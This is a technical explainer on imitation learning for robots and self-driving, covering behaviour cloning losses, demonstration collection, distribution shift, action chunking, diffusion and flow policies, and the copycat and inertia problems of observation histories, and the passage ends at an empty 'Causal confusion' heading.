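# Imitation learning from demonstrations: how safety depends on what the data covers

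## Learning a policy from recorded demonstrations

Imitation learning is a family of methods that train a machine to do a task from recordings of someone doing it. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions. In current systems, the policy is a neural network. An observation is the sensor data from one moment, such as two camera images and the angles of six joints. An action is a command to the motors, such as a set of target joint angles or a steering angle. Whoever supplies the recordings is called the expert, even if the performance is poor. The expert is usually a person but sometimes an existing control program.

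Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the usual reasons engineers choose imitation over other methods: a mathematical statement of what people want from a robot is hard to write, a robot may exploit gaps in that statement, and learning by trial and error on real hardware can be costly or unsafe. In 2026, most policies for robot arms and many for driving are based on imitation. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, describes data-collection factories where people's only job is to record demonstrations by steering robots through tasks. Laboratories also use such recordings to adapt vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions.

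### The training objective

A demonstration is one recorded run of the expert on a task, with an observation and an action at every step. The number of steps is the horizon, H. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) recorded a small robot arm at 30 frames a second as it picked up a ball and dropped it in a basket. The demonstrations set aside for testing averaged about 535 steps, or 18 seconds. A rollout is one run of the trained policy acting on its own.

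Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to get from demonstrations to a policy. It pools the steps of all demonstrations into N pairs of observation and action, (oᵢ, aᵢ), and adjusts the network's parameters θ until the network's output for each observation is close to what the expert did. Where the actions are discrete, such as "left", "straight" and "right", the policy assigns a probability to each, and training minimises the negative log-likelihood:

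$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$$

A policy that gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.1 on that pair. At a probability of 0.01 the loss is 4.6. Where the actions are continuous, such as joint angles, the policy outputs numbers, and the common choice is the squared error:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \pi_\theta(o_i) - a_i\rVert^2$$

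Minimising the negative log-likelihood and minimising the squared error give the same network if the policy's output is the centre of a bell curve of fixed width over possible actions. Variants are common. In the driving-simulator study *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) used squared error for steering. For throttle and brake, Kieto used the Huber loss, which grows only linearly once an error is large. Many robot policies predict a short sequence of actions at once, but training still compares their predictions with the expert's recorded actions.

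Neither formula has a term for what happens after the action. During training, the computer never runs the policy or queries the expert. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the policy acts, receives a numerical reward for the results, and is adjusted to increase that reward. Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to infer a reward function that would explain the expert's choices, then looks for a policy that maximises that reward.

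### How people record demonstrations

The most direct method is teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot. In the leader-follower form, the operator moves a lightweight copy of the arm and the real arm reproduces its joint angles, while a computer stores the joint positions, commands and camera images. Potter notes that data from the robot itself closely match the movements it can make. However, every hour of recording requires a robot and an operator. The operator often can't feel the object, so delicate handling is clumsy, and the recording usually doesn't include contact force. Potter believes that only a fraction of teleoperated data is useful for training.

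In virtual-reality control, the operator holds tracked hand controllers, often with a headset that shows the robot's camera view, and software turns the hand motion into a path for the gripper. The software also positions the elbow and shoulder, so the recording contains no human judgement about the arm's posture. Touch is usually missing here as well. If the operator stands in the room and looks past the headset or screen, the recording has another gap, because the operator reacts to things the robot's cameras do not show.

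People can record demonstrations without a robot by using hand-held grippers. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024) introduced one such gripper, with tasks that included washing a dish and folding a sweater with two hands. Velamoor, Lin and colleagues (*UMI-Live for In-The-Wild Bimanual Robotics Data Collection*, 2026) built a two-handed system with cameras, a laser scanner, motion sensors and an onboard computer; software afterwards reconstructs the path of each hand. They used its recordings to fine-tune two pretrained models, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, which then succeeded in 10 and 8 out of 10 trials, respectively, of a two-handed pick-and-place task. These recordings contain no robot joint angles or motor commands, so the engineer has to check separately whether a particular arm can reach as far and move as fast as the person did.

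Driving data come from instrumented cars, which log camera and laser-scanner readings together with steering, throttle and brake. The log does not contain the driver's intention, which can matter. In Kieto's simulated data, for example, the route information in the policy's input always followed the first available branch at a junction, so just before a turn it could contradict the turn the expert was about to make. The expert was the simulator's autopilot, which also had access to internal simulator data that cameras and laser scanners do not provide.

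### ALVINN and the missing corrections

With all these methods, demonstrations of accurate driving also leave out how to recover from mistakes, a problem recognised in work on one of the earliest driving networks. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, trained the first version without human demonstrations, using 1,200 computer-generated road scenes, each paired with the curvature that would bring the van back to the road centre. It drove 400 metres of wooded path at half a metre per second. Pomerleau warned that future training on a human driver would need examples of returning to the centre after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving.

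Pomerleau then built that version. A person drove the van for about five minutes at 4 miles an hour while the computer trained a small network to predict the driver's current steering direction from each camera image. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes two problems with this method. A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recording contains no images from a van that has drifted towards the edge and no steering commands that bring it back. A long straight stretch near the end of the drive also fills the training set with similar images, and the network then loses what it had learned about curves.

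Software filled in the missing data by shifting and rotating each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van stood up to 1.25 metres to the side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course. For each new image, a simple steering model calculated the command that would bring the van to the point the driver had been steering towards, a fixed distance ahead. A companion paper by Pomerleau, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, describes a variant that only shifts the images sideways, seven times to each side in steps of 0.25 metres. With the added images, the network could drive at the van's top speed of 20 miles an hour, including on parts of the road outside its training drive.

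This worked because the problem was unusually easy. The camera's position above the ground was known, so geometry gave the shifted image and a short calculation gave the right correction. The problem is harder for a robot that has knocked over a cup, because shifting the pixels of an upright cup does not produce a picture of the spill, and no simple formula gives the robot's next motion.

The shifted views left other gaps in the training data. Pomerleau trained one network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right. It drove well in that direction, but on the way back, with the ditch on the left, it swerved from one side of the road to the other. Inspection showed that the network relied heavily on the position of the ditch and had only weak detectors for the road itself.

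### Coverage and distribution shift

Four terms describe what went wrong, and the rest of the subject depends on them. On-expert error is how far the policy's actions differ from the expert's in situations that the expert visits. Execution error is how much worse the policy does than the expert when it acts on its own, or how far it strays from the expert's path. In symbols, let ℓ measure the difference between two actions, let d_E be the distribution of observations in the expert's runs, and let J be the expected total cost of a run over H steps. Then

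$$\text{on-expert error} = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim d_E}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(o), a_E)\big], \qquad \text{execution error} = J(\pi_\theta) - J(\pi_E)$$

where π_E is the expert and a_E the expert's action. Behaviour cloning reduces the left-hand quantity. The users of a robot care about the right-hand one.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets in use. It can be caused by the policy, as when the van drifts a little and the next image is one that no driver recorded, or by the environment, as when the ditch changes sides. Coverage is the extent to which the demonstrations include the situations the policy will meet, with correct actions for them. The actions need to be correct. For example, ALVINN's shifted images would have been useless or even harmful with the driver's original steering command attached.

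A policy that takes a new observation after every action may still fail to correct its mistakes. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) notes that feedback helps a robot respond to deviations but does not ensure that the demonstrations cover every unfamiliar situation. New observations help only if the policy has learned how to respond to them. The policy also has many chances to make an error. Kieto's policy made 20 decisions a second, or 1,200 in a one-minute drive, and each one affected the input to the next. A later section covers how fast such errors can grow.

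Coverage is also easy to misjudge. Kieto wrote a program to collect left turns, right turns and straight runs in balanced numbers. Yet 89% of the short windows of data used for training showed straight driving, because a 30-second recording of a turn consists mostly of the approach and the exit. Only 2% showed any braking. Throughout training, the error on right turns was about twice the error on straight driving.

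A policy still produces outputs in situations its data doesn't cover, and sometimes those outputs are good. Kieto saw the car leave the road, steer back and carry on, although the only off-centre data came from random starting positions that were off by at most 0.25 metres and 3 degrees. These are one person's observations, without systematic measurement, but they show that missing data does not make failure certain. The policy's behaviour in those situations depends on how the network extrapolates.

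### Why a low error can go with failed rollouts

The standard check in machine learning is to train on part of the data and measure the error on the held-out remainder. For a cloned policy, this estimates the error only in states the expert visits, because the held-out runs are also the expert's.

Cowling measured how far the two errors can diverge. The study trained four current kinds of policy (ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5) on 12 to 200 demonstrations of the ball task, computed their action error on 25 held-out demonstrations, and compared it with their success in 930 rollouts on the real arm. Among the models trained on 200 demonstrations, those with lower error tended to succeed less often. The rank correlation between error and success was +0.90, whereas it would be close to −1 if error were a useful predictor of success. Diffusion Policy trained on unedited recordings had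 the lowest error in the study but succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts.

The arm never left its rest position in 96% of the policy's rollouts. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. The closest match in the recordings is the short idle period before the demonstrator's first movement, when holding still is correct, so a policy that tends to do nothing scores well there. When Cowling removed the idle period from the training data, success in matched models rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70.

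These results come from one task on one arm, tested in dimmer light than the recordings. Most of the models' errors are also hard to compare because they cover predictions of different lengths. SmolVLA's and π0.5's errors cover the same length, and with 200 demonstrations they were nearly equal (4.98 and 5.11), while the success rates were 38% and 73%. Among rollouts in which the arm started to move, the rates were 71% and 73%. Held-out error was thus a fair guide to performance on the part of the task that the demonstrations covered, but it did not predict performance on the rest.

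Averaging the error causes a separate problem, even in familiar situations. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, give the example of a gripper moving a bottle. The brief grasp decides the outcome, but most of the measured error comes from the long transfer, which can follow many equally good paths. Across 27 policies in simulation, they found a rank correlation of −0.61 between ordinary held-out error and rollout success, so policies with lower error tended to succeed more often. Among five policies that differed only in their amount of training data, however, the correlation was +0.90, meaning that higher error tended to accompany greater success.

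### Success and safety

A rollout succeeds if it reaches the goal of the task, which is separate from whether it is safe. Cowling's motionless arm, for example, failed at its task almost every time but posed little danger. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, define safety as keeping risks within stated limits and list it separately from robustness, the ability to maintain task performance under disturbances.

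Kieto reports the opposite and more worrying case, in which a simulated car drove for hours without a collision while alone on the road. The autopilot that supplied its demonstrations ignored traffic lights and signs, and the recordings contained no other vehicles or pedestrians. The policy would get a perfect score if judged by completed routes, but nothing in its training data would teach it to stop at a red light or for a child, and Kieto does not claim that it would stop.

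Demonstrations show what the expert did, but not what the expert would have refused to do. A hundred recordings in which a knife never points at a person are equally consistent with a rule against pointing knives at people and with nobody having stood nearby. The squared-error objective doesn't supply the missing constraint, because it penalizes a two-centimetre deviation equally over an empty table and beside someone's hand. To penalize the second more heavily, an engineer has to change the loss. The alternative is to put a separate check on the robot's commands.

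## How a policy turns recent observations into a sequence of actions

Most current robot policies share one structure. An encoder condenses camera images, joint positions and, in some models, a written instruction into vectors. An action generator uses these vectors to produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. A low-level controller then drives the motors to follow the chunk. Policies differ mainly in the action generator, which affects what the robot does when demonstrations show different actions for the same situation and how soon it can react to a change.

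### From camera images to motor commands

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), a policy for two cheap arms, each with six joints and a gripper. The policy reads 14 joint positions and four camera images of 480 by 640 pixels. An image network turns each image into a 15 by 20 grid of vectors, each with 512 numbers. This gives 1,200 vectors for the four images, and the joint positions add one more. A transformer, a network that relates every vector in a set to every other, combines them and outputs a table with 14 columns and k rows, where each row contains the target positions for one future step.

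The targets are positions rather than forces. A feedback controller inside each motor repeatedly compares the target with the measured angle and drives the motor to reduce the difference, which also determines the force. When a gripper closes on a battery, the fingers stop at its surface while their target lies further in, and the remaining gap sets how hard they squeeze. Zhao and colleagues recorded the positions of the leader arm, which the operator moves, as the actions because the follower arm's positions would not have captured how hard to squeeze.

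The generator can use only the information the encoder passes on. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to thread a black cable tie in front of a black table top. It lifted the tie in 92% of trials but completed the task in only 20%. They attribute the low completion rate partly to the difficulty of locating the tie in the images.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) also take an instruction as input. In *π0* (2024), image encoders convert pictures into vectors of the kind a language model uses for words, and one pretrained network processes both. Gao and colleagues describe OpenVLA as combining two image encoders. One learned to match pictures with text, which helps identify the object named in the instruction. The other learned from pictures alone and supplies finer spatial detail, such as the location of a handle.

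### Observations read, actions predicted and actions executed

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy's timing with three numbers: the observation horizon $T_o$, the prediction horizon $T_p$ and the execution horizon $T_a$. The policy reads the latest $T_o$ observations and predicts $T_p$ actions. The robot carries out the first $T_a$ of them before the policy uses a new observation.

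Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, ran Diffusion Policy with 48 actions predicted and 24 executed, at 30 steps a second. Each chunk covered 1.6 seconds. The robot executed the first 0.8 seconds, discarded the rest and computed a new chunk from fresh images. The other policies in the study executed their whole chunks:

| Policy | Actions predicted | Actions executed | Time covered by the executed actions |
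|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 100 | 100 | 3.3 s |
| Diffusion Policy | 48 | 24 | 0.8 s |
| SmolVLA | 50 | 50 | 1.7 s |
| π0.5 | 50 | 50 | 1.7 s |

ACT uses only the current observation, so its $T_o$ is 1. The next section covers the problems caused by also using earlier observations.

### Why averaging fails when experts differ

Suppose a gripper has to pass a bottle, and half the demonstrations go round it on the left and half on the right. Let −1 stand for left, +1 for right and 0 for the bottle. The expected squared error of a prediction p is then

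$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(p-1)^2 = p^2 + 1$$

The loss is smallest at p = 0, so the trained policy steers the gripper into the bottle, although no demonstrator did that. A prediction of +1, which would pass the bottle safely, has twice the loss. In general, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the mean of the demonstrated actions for a given observation, so more demonstrations with the same even split do not help.

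Using absolute error instead of squared error only partly solves the problem. If the demonstrations split evenly between left (−1) and right (+1), the average absolute error is 1 for every prediction from −1 to +1, so minimizing it doesn't favor predictions that avoid the bottle. If 60% of the demonstrations go right, the absolute error is lowest at +1, while the squared error is lowest at 0.2, which is still close to the bottle.

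A policy can avoid this by learning a distribution over actions and sampling from it. Researchers call such policies generative, and they call a distribution with several separate peaks multimodal. But if the policy samples one action at a time, the gripper may go left at one step and right at the next. Chi and colleagues saw this in BeT, an earlier policy that did not commit to either side of an object. Sampling a whole chunk of actions together keeps them on the same side.

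### ACT's style variable

ACT's generator is a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an extra network reads the demonstrated chunk and the joint positions and outputs a distribution over a short vector z, the "style variable". The main network then has to reproduce the chunk from the observation and a sample of z. If z indicates that this demonstration went left, the main network has no need to average left and right. With a the demonstrated chunk, â the predicted one and q the distribution of z, the loss is

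$$L = \lVert \hat a - a\rVert_1 + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

The first term is the absolute error, which Zhao and colleagues found more precise than squared error. The second grows as the distribution of z departs from a standard bell curve, which limits how much information z can carry about the chunk. This limit matters because no demonstrated chunk exists when the robot acts on its own, so the policy drops the extra network and sets z to zero, the centre of the bell curve. ACT therefore always produces the same chunk for the same observation, but the loss does not guarantee that z = 0 corresponds to one of the demonstrated routes.

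The weight β has to be small enough for z to remain useful. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) derives an upper limit on β, above which its guarantee of separate actions for one observation no longer holds. In the extreme case, z carries no information beyond the observation, and the averaging problem returns.

Zhao and colleagues tested the style variable by removing it in two simulated tasks. With scripted demonstrations, the success rate hardly changed, because the script always acted in the same way. With human demonstrations, the success rate fell from 35.3% to 2%.

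They also varied the chunk length. Average success rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100, then fell slightly at 200 and 400. One reason they give is that longer chunks leave fewer decisions in which errors can build up. The other reason is that chunks help the policy handle pauses in the demonstrations. A single image of a motionless arm does not show how long the demonstrator has been waiting, but a chunk can contain both the end of the pause and the movement that follows.

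This second benefit requires the chunk to be longer than the pause. Cowling's demonstrations typically began with 2.8 seconds of idling, so Diffusion Policy's 1.6-second chunks could consist entirely of holding still. As the previous section described, that policy hardly ever moved until Cowling removed the idle period. ACT's chunks extended beyond the idle period, and ACT did not have the problem. But chunk length cannot be the whole explanation. SmolVLA and π0.5 used chunks of the same length, yet SmolVLA failed to start in 47% of rollouts while π0.5 started reliably.

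### Diffusion Policy

Diffusion Policy turns random numbers into a chunk in small steps. During training, the computer takes a demonstrated chunk A, draws a noise level k, and adds random noise εᵏ of the corresponding size. The network $\varepsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy chunk, the encoded observations O and the noise level, and learns to predict the noise:

$$L = \big\lVert \varepsilon^k - \varepsilon_\theta(O,\, A + \varepsilon^k,\, k)\big\rVert^2$$

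On the robot, the policy starts with pure noise, $A^K$, and applies the network K times:

$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\big(A^k - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^k, k) + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)\big)$$

Each pass subtracts part of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise. The numbers α, γ and σ follow a fixed schedule. The last pass produces the chunk.

Chi and colleagues compare each pass to a slightly random step downhill, in a landscape where the demonstrated actions lie in the valleys. In the bottle example, there is one valley for each side of the bottle, and the random numbers determine which valley the chunk ends up in. In a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block, their policy approached the block from the left and right about equally often and kept to one side within each rollout.

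Repeated passes take time, so the policy encodes the images once per chunk instead of once per pass. Chi and colleagues also used a faster sampling method, with 100 noise levels in training but only 10 passes on the robot. A chunk then took 0.1 seconds to compute on a consumer graphics card. They reported that success improved by an average of 46.9% over earlier methods across 15 tasks. On a real robot, their policy completed the block-pushing task in 95% of trials, compared with 20% and 0% for the best versions of two older policies.

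### Flow matching in π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA

Flow matching also starts with noise, but the network predicts a velocity, which tells the computer in which direction to move the noisy chunk and how far. Training draws random noise z and a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the noise with a demonstrated chunk a:

$$I_t = t\,a + (1-t)\,z, \qquad L = \big\lVert b_\theta(I_t, t, o) - (a - z)\big\rVert^2$$

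The target a − z is the straight line from the noise to the demonstration. To generate a chunk, the policy draws $x_0 = z$ and takes n equal steps from t = 0 to t = 1:

$$x_{t+1/n} = x_t + \tfrac{1}{n}\, b_\theta(x_t, t, o)$$

The loss is again a squared error, so it also produces an average. As *MARS Policy* (2026) points out, the network learns the mean velocity at each noisy point. The bottle example shows why the two routes can nevertheless survive. For demonstrations split evenly between −1 and +1, the ideal velocity is

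$$b_t(x) = \frac{\tanh\!\big(t x/(1-t)^2\big) - x}{1-t}$$

With ten steps, an action that starts at x = 0.5 first drifts towards the bottle, to about 0.35, then turns away and ends at +1. An action that starts at −0.5 ends at −1. One that starts at exactly 0 stays there, but random noise almost never takes that value. Early on, the noise makes it unclear which route a sample belongs to, so the mean velocity points to the middle. As the noise fades, each point belongs almost entirely to one route. With a single step, every action ends at 0, where squared-error regression would put it.

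π0 connects this generator to a pretrained vision-language model. A separate set of weights, the action expert, has one slot for each action in the chunk. All slots exchange information, so the prediction for an early action can depend on a later one. SmolVLA and π0.5 follow the same plan with different pretrained models. In Cowling's study, π0.5 had 4.14 billion weights, of which the action expert held 693 million, and it generated 50 actions in ten steps.

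Some newer designs need only one pass. *ESP* (2026) trains a network that converts noise and an observation directly into a chunk, using a loss called the energy score. In its standard form, with X and X′ two independently generated chunks, the score is

$$\mathbb E\lVert X - a\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb E\lVert X - X'\rVert$$

The first term is small when the generated chunks are close to the demonstrations, and the second lowers the score when those chunks differ from each other. In the bottle example, a policy that always drives into the bottle scores 1, and so does one that always goes right. A policy that goes left half the time and right half the time scores 0.5. Lower is better, so training favours the mixture of routes, and it does so without step-by-step integration.

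### Action tokens

A language model produces text as a sequence of tokens, each chosen from a fixed list. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) and the open model OpenVLA (2024) use the same procedure for actions. They divide the range of each number in the command into 256 bins and assign a token to each bin. The model then assigns a probability to every next token, given the observation o and the tokens already chosen:

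$$p(u_1,\dots,u_n \mid o) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p(u_j \mid u_1,\dots,u_{j-1}, o)$$

Training minimises the negative log-likelihood from the previous section. The model can assign a probability of one half each to "left" and "right". Once it samples one, the later tokens depend on that choice, so they can stay on the same side.

Dividing actions into bins limits their precision. If a joint's 180-degree range is divided into 256 bins, each bin is 0.7 degrees wide, and rounding can be off by up to half of that. At the end of a 750-millimetre arm, like the ones Zhao and colleagues used, that error can move the gripper by up to 4.6 millimetres, enough to miss a battery slot. RT-2 and OpenVLA reduce the problem by predicting small changes in the gripper's position instead of joint angles.

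The other difficulty is the number of tokens. If a model outputs one token per number, a chunk of 50 actions for 14 joints takes 700 predictions in sequence. At high control rates, each number is also nearly equal to the one before, so the model can achieve a low loss by copying the previous value. FAST (Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) first compresses the chunk by representing each joint's motion as a sum of slow and fast waves, rounding the waves' amplitudes, and merging common combinations into single tokens. Smooth motion needs few waves, so the sequence becomes much shorter.

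Zhao and colleagues compared ACT with RT-1 (RT-2's predecessor) and BeT, both of which use bins. ACT opened a plastic bag in 88% of trials and inserted a battery in 96%, while RT-1 and BeT failed every trial of both tasks. RT-1 and BeT also differed from ACT in predicting one action at a time, so bins alone may not explain the gap.

### Delayed reaction to change

While the robot carries out a chunk, the motor controllers still correct the joint angles, but new camera images have no influence on the actions. If something changes just after the policy has read an observation, the delay before a response is about

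$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{T_a}{\text{steps per second}} + \text{computing time}$$

For ACT in Cowling's study, the first term was 3.3 seconds, long enough for a person walking at 1.4 metres a second to cover 4.7 metres. In Diffusion Policy's 0.8 seconds, the same person covers 1.1 metres.

The simplest way to make a policy react faster is to execute fewer actions from each predicted sequence. Chi and colleagues found that executing 8 steps worked best in most of their tasks, because fewer made the motion inconsistent and more made the reactions too slow. Zhao and colleagues got their best results with chunks of 100 actions. The two findings are compatible because nothing in Zhao and colleagues' simulated tasks moved unless the robot moved it, so slow reactions did little harm.

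ACT can also compute a new chunk at every step, so that many chunks contain a prediction for the same moment. The robot then executes the average of these predictions, weighted by $w_i = \exp(-m\,i)$, where i = 0 is the oldest prediction. Zhao and colleagues call this temporal ensembling. It makes the motion smoother, and it raised success by 3.3 percentage points.

However, temporal ensembling only partly reduces the delay. With chunks of 100 actions at 50 steps a second, half of the predictions being averaged one second after a change are still based on images from before it. Any positive m gives these outdated predictions more than half of the weight. Averaging can also bring back the problem with the bottle if older chunks go left and newer ones go right.

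Another approach computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one, so the robot does not have to stop and wait. Gao and colleagues note that the system must then decide when to replace the earlier plan in response to new observations. The new chunk may also conflict with the old one. If the old chunk passes the bottle on the left and the new one passes it on the right, switching between them produces a jerk or a collision.

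Real-time chunking (Black and colleagues, 2025) addresses the transition between chunks. If computing a chunk takes 0.1 seconds at 50 steps a second, the robot executes five more actions of the old chunk before the new one is ready. The method fixes those five actions in the new chunk and uses the flow model to fill in the rest to match, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. Bidirectional Decoding (Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead samples several candidate chunks at each step. It ranks candidates higher if they agree with the previous plan and if a well-trained policy is more likely to produce them than a weaker one. The robot can then use new observations frequently without constantly switching between routes, but each decision requires more computation.

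*FluentAct* (2026) concerns how vision-language-action models connect one chunk of actions to the next during asynchronous control, and *πR²* (2026) concerns flow policies that react in real time. A policy that reacts faster still depends on what its demonstrations cover.

### The dispute over why generative policies work

The common explanation for the success of diffusion and flow policies is that human demonstrations are multimodal and regression averages them. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested this on 28 benchmarks in *Much Ado About Noising*. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because the generative policies used more powerful networks than the regression policies. They gave both kinds the same networks, including the pretrained π0, and fed the regression version zeros in place of the noise and time inputs.

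With equal networks, flow policies were more than 5% better on only a few tasks. Those tasks required high precision, such as Tool-Hang, which involves inserting a hook and hanging a tool on it. There was no substantial gap on block pushing, which researchers often cite as multimodal.

Pan and colleagues then looked for separate routes in the trained flow policies. They sampled many chunks in situations where several choices seemed equally good and found one cluster of actions each time. They also replaced the random starting noise with zero, and separately averaged the chunks from 64 random starts. In the bottle example, both changes would cause a collision. On the benchmarks, they hardly mattered:

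| How the policy chose its chunk | Block pushing | Kitchen | Tool-Hang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Zero noise | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Average of 64 chunks | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

In a further experiment, Pan and colleagues removed variation from the demonstrations by running a trained flow policy on Tool-Hang without random noise and using its runs as new training data. Flow still did better than regression, succeeding 72% of the time compared with 64%, but the gap was smaller than on the original human data, where the rates were 78% and 58%. Because the gap fell from 20 percentage points to 8, variation between demonstrations may account for part of flow's advantage on this task, though the new data may also have been easier to imitate in other ways.

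Pan and colleagues' explanation for the missing routes is that observations contain many numbers and demonstrations are few, so two demonstrators rarely act differently on nearly identical observations. A regression policy can then use small differences between observations to learn "left" for one and "right" for the other. When the researchers built artificial data with two actions for the same state, the regression policy produced an action between the two, while the flow policy learned both.

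To find out what does produce the advantage, they designed the minimal iterative policy (MIP), which predicts each chunk in two passes. The first pass predicts the chunk from the observation. The second receives the observation and 0.9 times the first prediction, and predicts the chunk again. During training, the second pass receives 0.9a + 0.1z, where a is the demonstrated chunk and z is noise, and learns to recover a. MIP doesn't learn a distribution and uses no randomness on the robot, yet it roughly matched flow policies that used nine passes. In LIBERO-10, a set of long simulated tasks, success rates were 82.2% for MIP, 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression with squared error.

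The design needed both the noise and the second pass. Adding noise to a single pass performed the same as ordinary regression, and two passes without noise did worse. Pan and colleagues suggest that the noise prepares the second pass for errors in the first. All the methods had similar errors on held-out demonstrations, but in states slightly off the demonstrated path, the actions from flow and MIP stayed closer to combinations of what the expert had done in nearby states. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established the mechanism behind this.

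In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, removing the style variable z almost eliminated success on human data but left it unchanged on scripted data. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that multimodality is unimportant. Part of the drop may come from the loss function, because their version without z used absolute error, and regression with absolute error reached only 62.4% in Pan and colleagues' tests on LIBERO-10.

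Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) give another reason to doubt the common explanation in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. They find, in theory and simulation, that diffusion policies and chunks can help even when the expert always acts in the same way.

Zhou, You and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning*, attribute the gap between regression and generative policies to the way squared error treats large errors. They found many more very large differences between predicted and demonstrated actions than a bell curve would produce, and the typical size of the error varied with the situation. Under squared error, an example's influence on training grows in proportion to its error, so a few badly predicted examples can dominate training while the rest remain poorly learned. The low-noise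 part of flow training spreads this influence more evenly.

Their alternative, HT, predicts one chunk and also the expected size of its error, σ. With r the error, d the number of values in the chunk and ν a setting for how common large errors are, the loss is

$$\frac{d}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{\nu+d}{2}\log\!\left(1+\frac{\lVert r\rVert^2}{\nu\sigma^2}\right)$$

If ν equals d, an error ten times the expected size has about a fifth of the influence of an error of the expected size, whereas under squared error it would have ten times the influence. On nine tasks from the RoboMimic benchmark, with one type of network, the best checkpoints had an average success rate of 81.7% for squared error, 93.8% for diffusion and 95.3% for HT. With another type of network, the averages were 94.3% for diffusion and 91.9% for HT. On a set of humanoid-robot tasks, training the action generator from scratch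 gave 5.8% for squared error, 14.0% for flow and 33.5% for HT.

HT gives a single output for each observation, so its success can't come from representing alternative routes. Its results and MIP's are strong evidence that these benchmarks rarely require a policy to choose between routes. The size of the remaining gap is less settled. Zhou and colleagues found a 12-point difference between squared error and diffusion with the same network, while Pan and colleagues found near parity on most tasks. The choice of tasks may explain part of this disagreement, since RoboMimic includes Tool-Hang and other tasks on which both groups' results favour generative policies.

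HT's treatment of large errors could also make the policy less safe. The loss reduces the influence of badly predicted actions, which may be slips by the operator but may also be rare and necessary corrections, such as pulling back after a missed grasp. Success rates on standard tasks might not show whether the policy has learned these corrections, because it rarely needs them if it makes few mistakes.

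## How past observations can mislead a policy

One camera frame shows where the car ahead is but not how fast it is moving, and it may not show what the robot has already done. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (Agarwal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated grasp-and-return task in which a robot moves a brick from one side of a table to the centre, withdraws, and then returns the brick to the side it came from. Once the brick is in the centre, the image no longer shows which side that was. Policies that read only four observations also failed at handling the brick. A gripper holding a brick looks the same on the way into the centre and on the way out, so the policies switched between the two motions. The arm jittered into positions that no demonstration contained, where it collided or missed its grasp.

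For years, researchers found that giving driving and robot policies a longer observation history often made them worse instead of better. Wang and colleagues trained two identical networks to drive in a realistic video game, but also gave one of them the car's past positions. The network with this history predicted held-out demonstrations better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. When it drove, it covered about half as much distance as the other network and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other.

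### How repeating the last action lowers the loss

Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 20 seconds and then drives for 10, recorded at 20 steps a second. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong on only one of the 600 steps, when the light turns green. It can infer that action from two successive frames, which show whether the car was moving. But when the policy drives, the previous action is its own. Once it brakes to a stop, the next frames show a stationary car, so it keeps braking even after the light turns green. In a moving car, the same rule would keep the throttle on when a pedestrian steps into the road.

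Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. They expect it where consecutive expert actions are strongly correlated and the history reveals the earlier ones. For a continuous action with variance σ² and correlation ρ between consecutive steps, the expected squared error of copying is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a_t - a_{t-1})^2\big] = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

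At ρ = 0.99, this is 2% of the variance, so a network that copies has little remaining loss from which to learn what the driver was responding to.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, 2019) examines the inertia problem, in which a stopped car stays stopped. In most recorded frames of a stationary car, the driver is still waiting, so a policy can learn that low speed means no throttle. A speed reading is enough to cause this, even without earlier images, because the current speed results from past actions.

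### Causal confusion

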